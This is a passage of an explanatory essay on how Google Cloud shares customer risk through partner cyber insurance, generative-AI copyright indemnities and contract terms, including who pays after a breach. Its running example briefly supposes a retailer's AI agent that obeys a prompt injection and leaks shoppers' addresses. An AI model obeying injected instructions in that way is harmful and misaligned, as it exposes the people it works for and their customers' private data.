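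The policy covered more than the Risk Manager report assessed. It protected against incidents anywhere in the customer's own corporate environment as well as incidents related to Google Cloud (Allianz Commercial, 2021). An insurer could use the report to learn about a company's public storage folders, but not about the laptops in its warehouse.

According to Atlas Magazine's *Google Cloud, AGCS and Munich Re to launch a cyber insurance* (2021), AGCS and Munich Re designed the policy for companies with annual revenue of $500 million to $5 billion, so a small retailer could not have bought it at launch. The two insurers sold it only in the United States and would equally split covered losses of up to $50 million.

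Google Cloud's *Risk Protection Program* was slow to move beyond its trial stage. In April 2024, it was still labelled "Preview" and listed the same two insurers. A year later, Hansen and Shokrai (2025) announced in *Expanding our Risk Protection Program with new insurance partners and AI coverage* that Beazley and Chubb were joining Munich Re, but did not mention Allianz. Munich Re also brought in HSB, a subsidiary that focuses on small and medium-sized businesses. This opened the programme to companies like the retailer. Wells (2025) reported in *Google Cloud expands Risk Protection Program across EMEA* that the programme now extended to more than 30 markets in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Chubb was still advertising it in May 2026.

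The process has changed little. A tool called Cyber Insurance Hub now compares the customer's settings with the CIS Benchmarks, a standard set of recommended settings, and the customer shares the results with its chosen insurers. Beazley lets some companies that run mainly on Google Cloud replace the usual application with a one-page statement. In a customer quote Google chose for its announcement, Justinian Fortenberry, the CISO of the online marketplace Etsy, said that he sends his data by pressing one button, and that knowing what the insurers will look at helps him prepare for their questions. Hansen and Shokrai wrote that good security could "potentially" earn better prices, but gave no figures for premiums saved or breaches avoided.

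The 2025 expansion also added "affirmative" AI cover for customers' Google-related AI workloads. Affirmative cover names a risk in the policy, so that the customer and insurer do not argue later about whether general wording includes it. According to Chubb's *Google Cloud Risk Protection Programme*, the insurer adds this cover through a "Google Endorsement", an amendment to the policy.

Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND read the policy documents that insurers file with US regulators and found that some insurers exclude AI losses, while most take no stated position (Hinton, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, 2026). A policy that doesn't mention AI may still pay for such losses. National Law Review's *Affirmative Artificial Intelligence Insurance Coverages Emerge* (2025) argued that new AI-specific policies should not reduce the cover for AI losses under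 existing ones. But customers whose policies don't mention AI may learn what is covered only after making a claim.

### Whether Google shares the loss

In 2022, a host of the Google Cloud Platform Podcast, who had assumed that shared fate must involve insurance, pointed out that an insurer's house does not burn down with the customer's. Venables replied that there was "definitely" a shared fate in the insurance, because the insurers had examined Google's platform and Google stood behind the partnership. He then described his broader philosophy.

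Unlike the home insurers in the host's comparison, Google does not pay for the damage. Allianz and Munich Re each took half of the original cover, which left no part of a claim for Google to pay. In the 2025 version, Google supplies the tool and its partners supply the policies. Google could have accepted some of the risk, for instance by paying the first part of every claim, but neither its 2021 announcement nor its 2025 one describes such an arrangement.

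The insurers pay for a breach, and customers fund the insurers through their premiums. Google would still suffer indirectly if its customers made many claims, because insurers might raise their prices or leave the programme, and Google's cloud would look less safe. This gives Google a reason to care about customers' settings, but it is the same commercial reason Venables gave for secure defaults.

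### The two copyright indemnities

Google agreed in October 2023 to bear some of its customers' losses. In *Shared fate* (2023), Neal Suggs, then a vice president in Google Cloud's legal department, and Phil Venables announced two indemnities, which are contractual promises to cover specified losses that another party suffers or legal claims made against it.

Suppose the retailer uses Gemini to write descriptions of the books it sells, and a publisher sues the retailer, claiming that Google copied the publisher's catalogue to train the model. The training-data indemnity covers that claim. Suggs and Venables acknowledged that the indemnity was "not a new protection", since Google already indemnified customers against intellectual property claims over its services. But customers had asked Google to say explicitly that this included training data.

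The publisher might instead complain that one of the retailer's descriptions repeats the publisher's text. The generated-output indemnity, which was the new part of the offer, covers this claim. Google takes on more responsibility here because the customer's prompt helps produce the output, whereas Google alone chooses the training data. In return, customers must not try to infringe anyone's rights and must use the tools Google provides, such as those that cite sources. Google put both indemnities in its public terms, so existing customers received them without renegotiating.

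The conditions on generated output are stricter than the announcement suggested. Under the Google Cloud terms in force in July 2026, the promise applies only to unmodified output from a listed service that the customer pays for. If an employee rewrites the book description, the new version is not covered. The retailer also loses protection if it should have known that the text probably infringed someone's rights, keeps using the text after the publisher complains, or ignores or switches off Google's filters and citations. It must have the rights to any data it used to customise the model. Google also does not cover trademark claims that arise from using the output in trade, so the retailer would have to deal with a claim over a generated slogan that resembled a rival's.

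These exclusions do not apply to the training-data indemnity, but neither promise covers models that Google's platform offers under separate terms, such as open models or other companies' models.

Google Cloud's list of covered services, dated 22 April (Google Cloud, 2026), includes Gemini in Google's office software, Gemini Enterprise and NotebookLM Enterprise. Developers who build software on the Agent Platform are covered for output from five families of Google models, including Gemini and the image generator Imagen, but only for "generally available" versions. In June 2026, Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* still listed Gemini 3.1 Pro as a preview. A developer who wants the newest model may therefore have to go without the output indemnity for a while.

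In *Google offers to share the fate of its generative AI customers* (2023), the law firm Addleshaw Goddard asked whether the original offer would mean much in practice and answered "sort of". The firm welcomed the inclusion of training data, which was the subject of several early lawsuits, and noted that the indemnities had no monetary cap. But it found that they covered only some products, required customers to take certain steps, and limited the losses customers could recover. Google would pay only damages that a court finally awarded and settlements that Google had approved. On that reading, the retailer could not recover the sales it lost while it took down and rewrote its catalogue.

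Google's competitors made similar offers that autumn. In September 2023, Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers of its Copilot assistant and pay any judgment or settlement, provided they used its built-in filters. OpenAI followed in November with its "Copyright Shield" for paying business customers and developers. Addleshaw Goddard thought the shield had limited value because OpenAI capped it at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. At the end of 2023, Google's offer was at least as generous as the other two, but all three covered copyright or other intellectual property claims, not security.

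### Who would pay for the retailer's leak

Neither of Google's indemnities would help the retailer after the prompt injection. They cover intellectual property, and shoppers whose addresses leaked would complain about a loss of privacy.

Other parts of the contract place responsibility on the retailer. Google Cloud added terms for agents in April 2025, and under the July 2026 version the customer is "solely responsible" for what an agent does, for authorising its access to data and for supervising it once it is in use. The customer is also solely responsible for its use or non-use of Google's safety filters. Under these terms, the retailer is responsible for the agent's broad access, the missing filter and what the agent did after it obeyed the attacker. The shared responsibility model left responsibility for the agent's actions unclear.

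Google added those terms in the same month that it announced the expanded insurance programme at its annual conference. It left customers with the risk from agents but introduced them to insurers that would sell them cover for some of it.

The retailer would have a better claim if Google had broken one of its own promises. Google's general terms commit it to maintaining technical, organisational and physical measures to protect customers' data (Google Cloud, 2025). If a failure in those measures had caused the leak, the retailer could seek limited damages. According to SaaSGuard (2026), an automated review of the contract, the limit is the fees the customer paid in the 12 months before the event. Google's service terms also tie the limit to fees, since customers who buy through a reseller must disclose what they paid so that Google can calculate the limit. For free services, the clause that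 ConductAtlas quotes sets it at $5,000.

Suppose the retailer had paid Google $60,000 over the year and the leak cost it $900,000. Even if the retailer proved that Google was entirely to blame, it could recover at most $60,000 from Google and would have to find the other $840,000 elsewhere. A copyright claim of the same size that met the conditions would not have this cap.

Some reasons support treating the two differently. One flaw in Google's platform could expose thousands of customers at once, and a provider that paid for every leak would also be paying for customers who had ignored its warnings. But the output indemnity already deals with careless customers by requiring them to keep Google's filters on. Google could make a similar offer on security, with a higher liability cap for customers who kept its recommended settings and suffered a breach anyway. Google would then pay when its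 defaults failed, whereas the insurance and the current contract cost it little in such cases.

The contract can also require the retailer to pay Google. ConductAtlas, which summarises contracts by machine, reports that customers must defend Google when a third party sues over the customer's data or applications. It also reports that a revision dated 12 October 2026 extended the customer's indemnity to breaches involving AI agents. If a shopper sued Google over the leaked addresses, Google might ask the retailer to pay for its defence.

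Customers face a similar problem when strangers find their API keys in public web pages. The general terms make the customer responsible for any use of its account and for the security of its passwords, including "any keys for Google APIs". A customer could fairly reply that it had followed Google's own advice, but it would be relying on that advice against the wording of a contract it had accepted. Large companies can negotiate a separate agreement that replaces the online terms, but a small retailer usually clicks to accept them.

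That leaves the retailer's own insurance as the most likely source of money. The Stack's *Beazley and Chubb join Munich Re in "risk protection program"* lists forensic investigators, data recovery and legal advice among the services that policies in Google's programme provide after a breach. The affirmative AI cover should also make it harder for an insurer to refuse a claim just because an AI agent was involved, though the amount paid would still depend on the policy's limits and exclusions.

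The retailer could be less sure with an ordinary policy. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) notes that the insurer AXA XL includes an AI-related data breach among four kinds of loss that may involve different types of policy, but does not specify which policy would pay for which loss. Allianz finds that many AI losses are already included in claims on cyber, product liability and company directors' policies, and that most insurers are not yet equipped to track them (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*). Until insurers can track these losses, they will have little data for judging how much an agent with access to every order should add to the retailer's premium.
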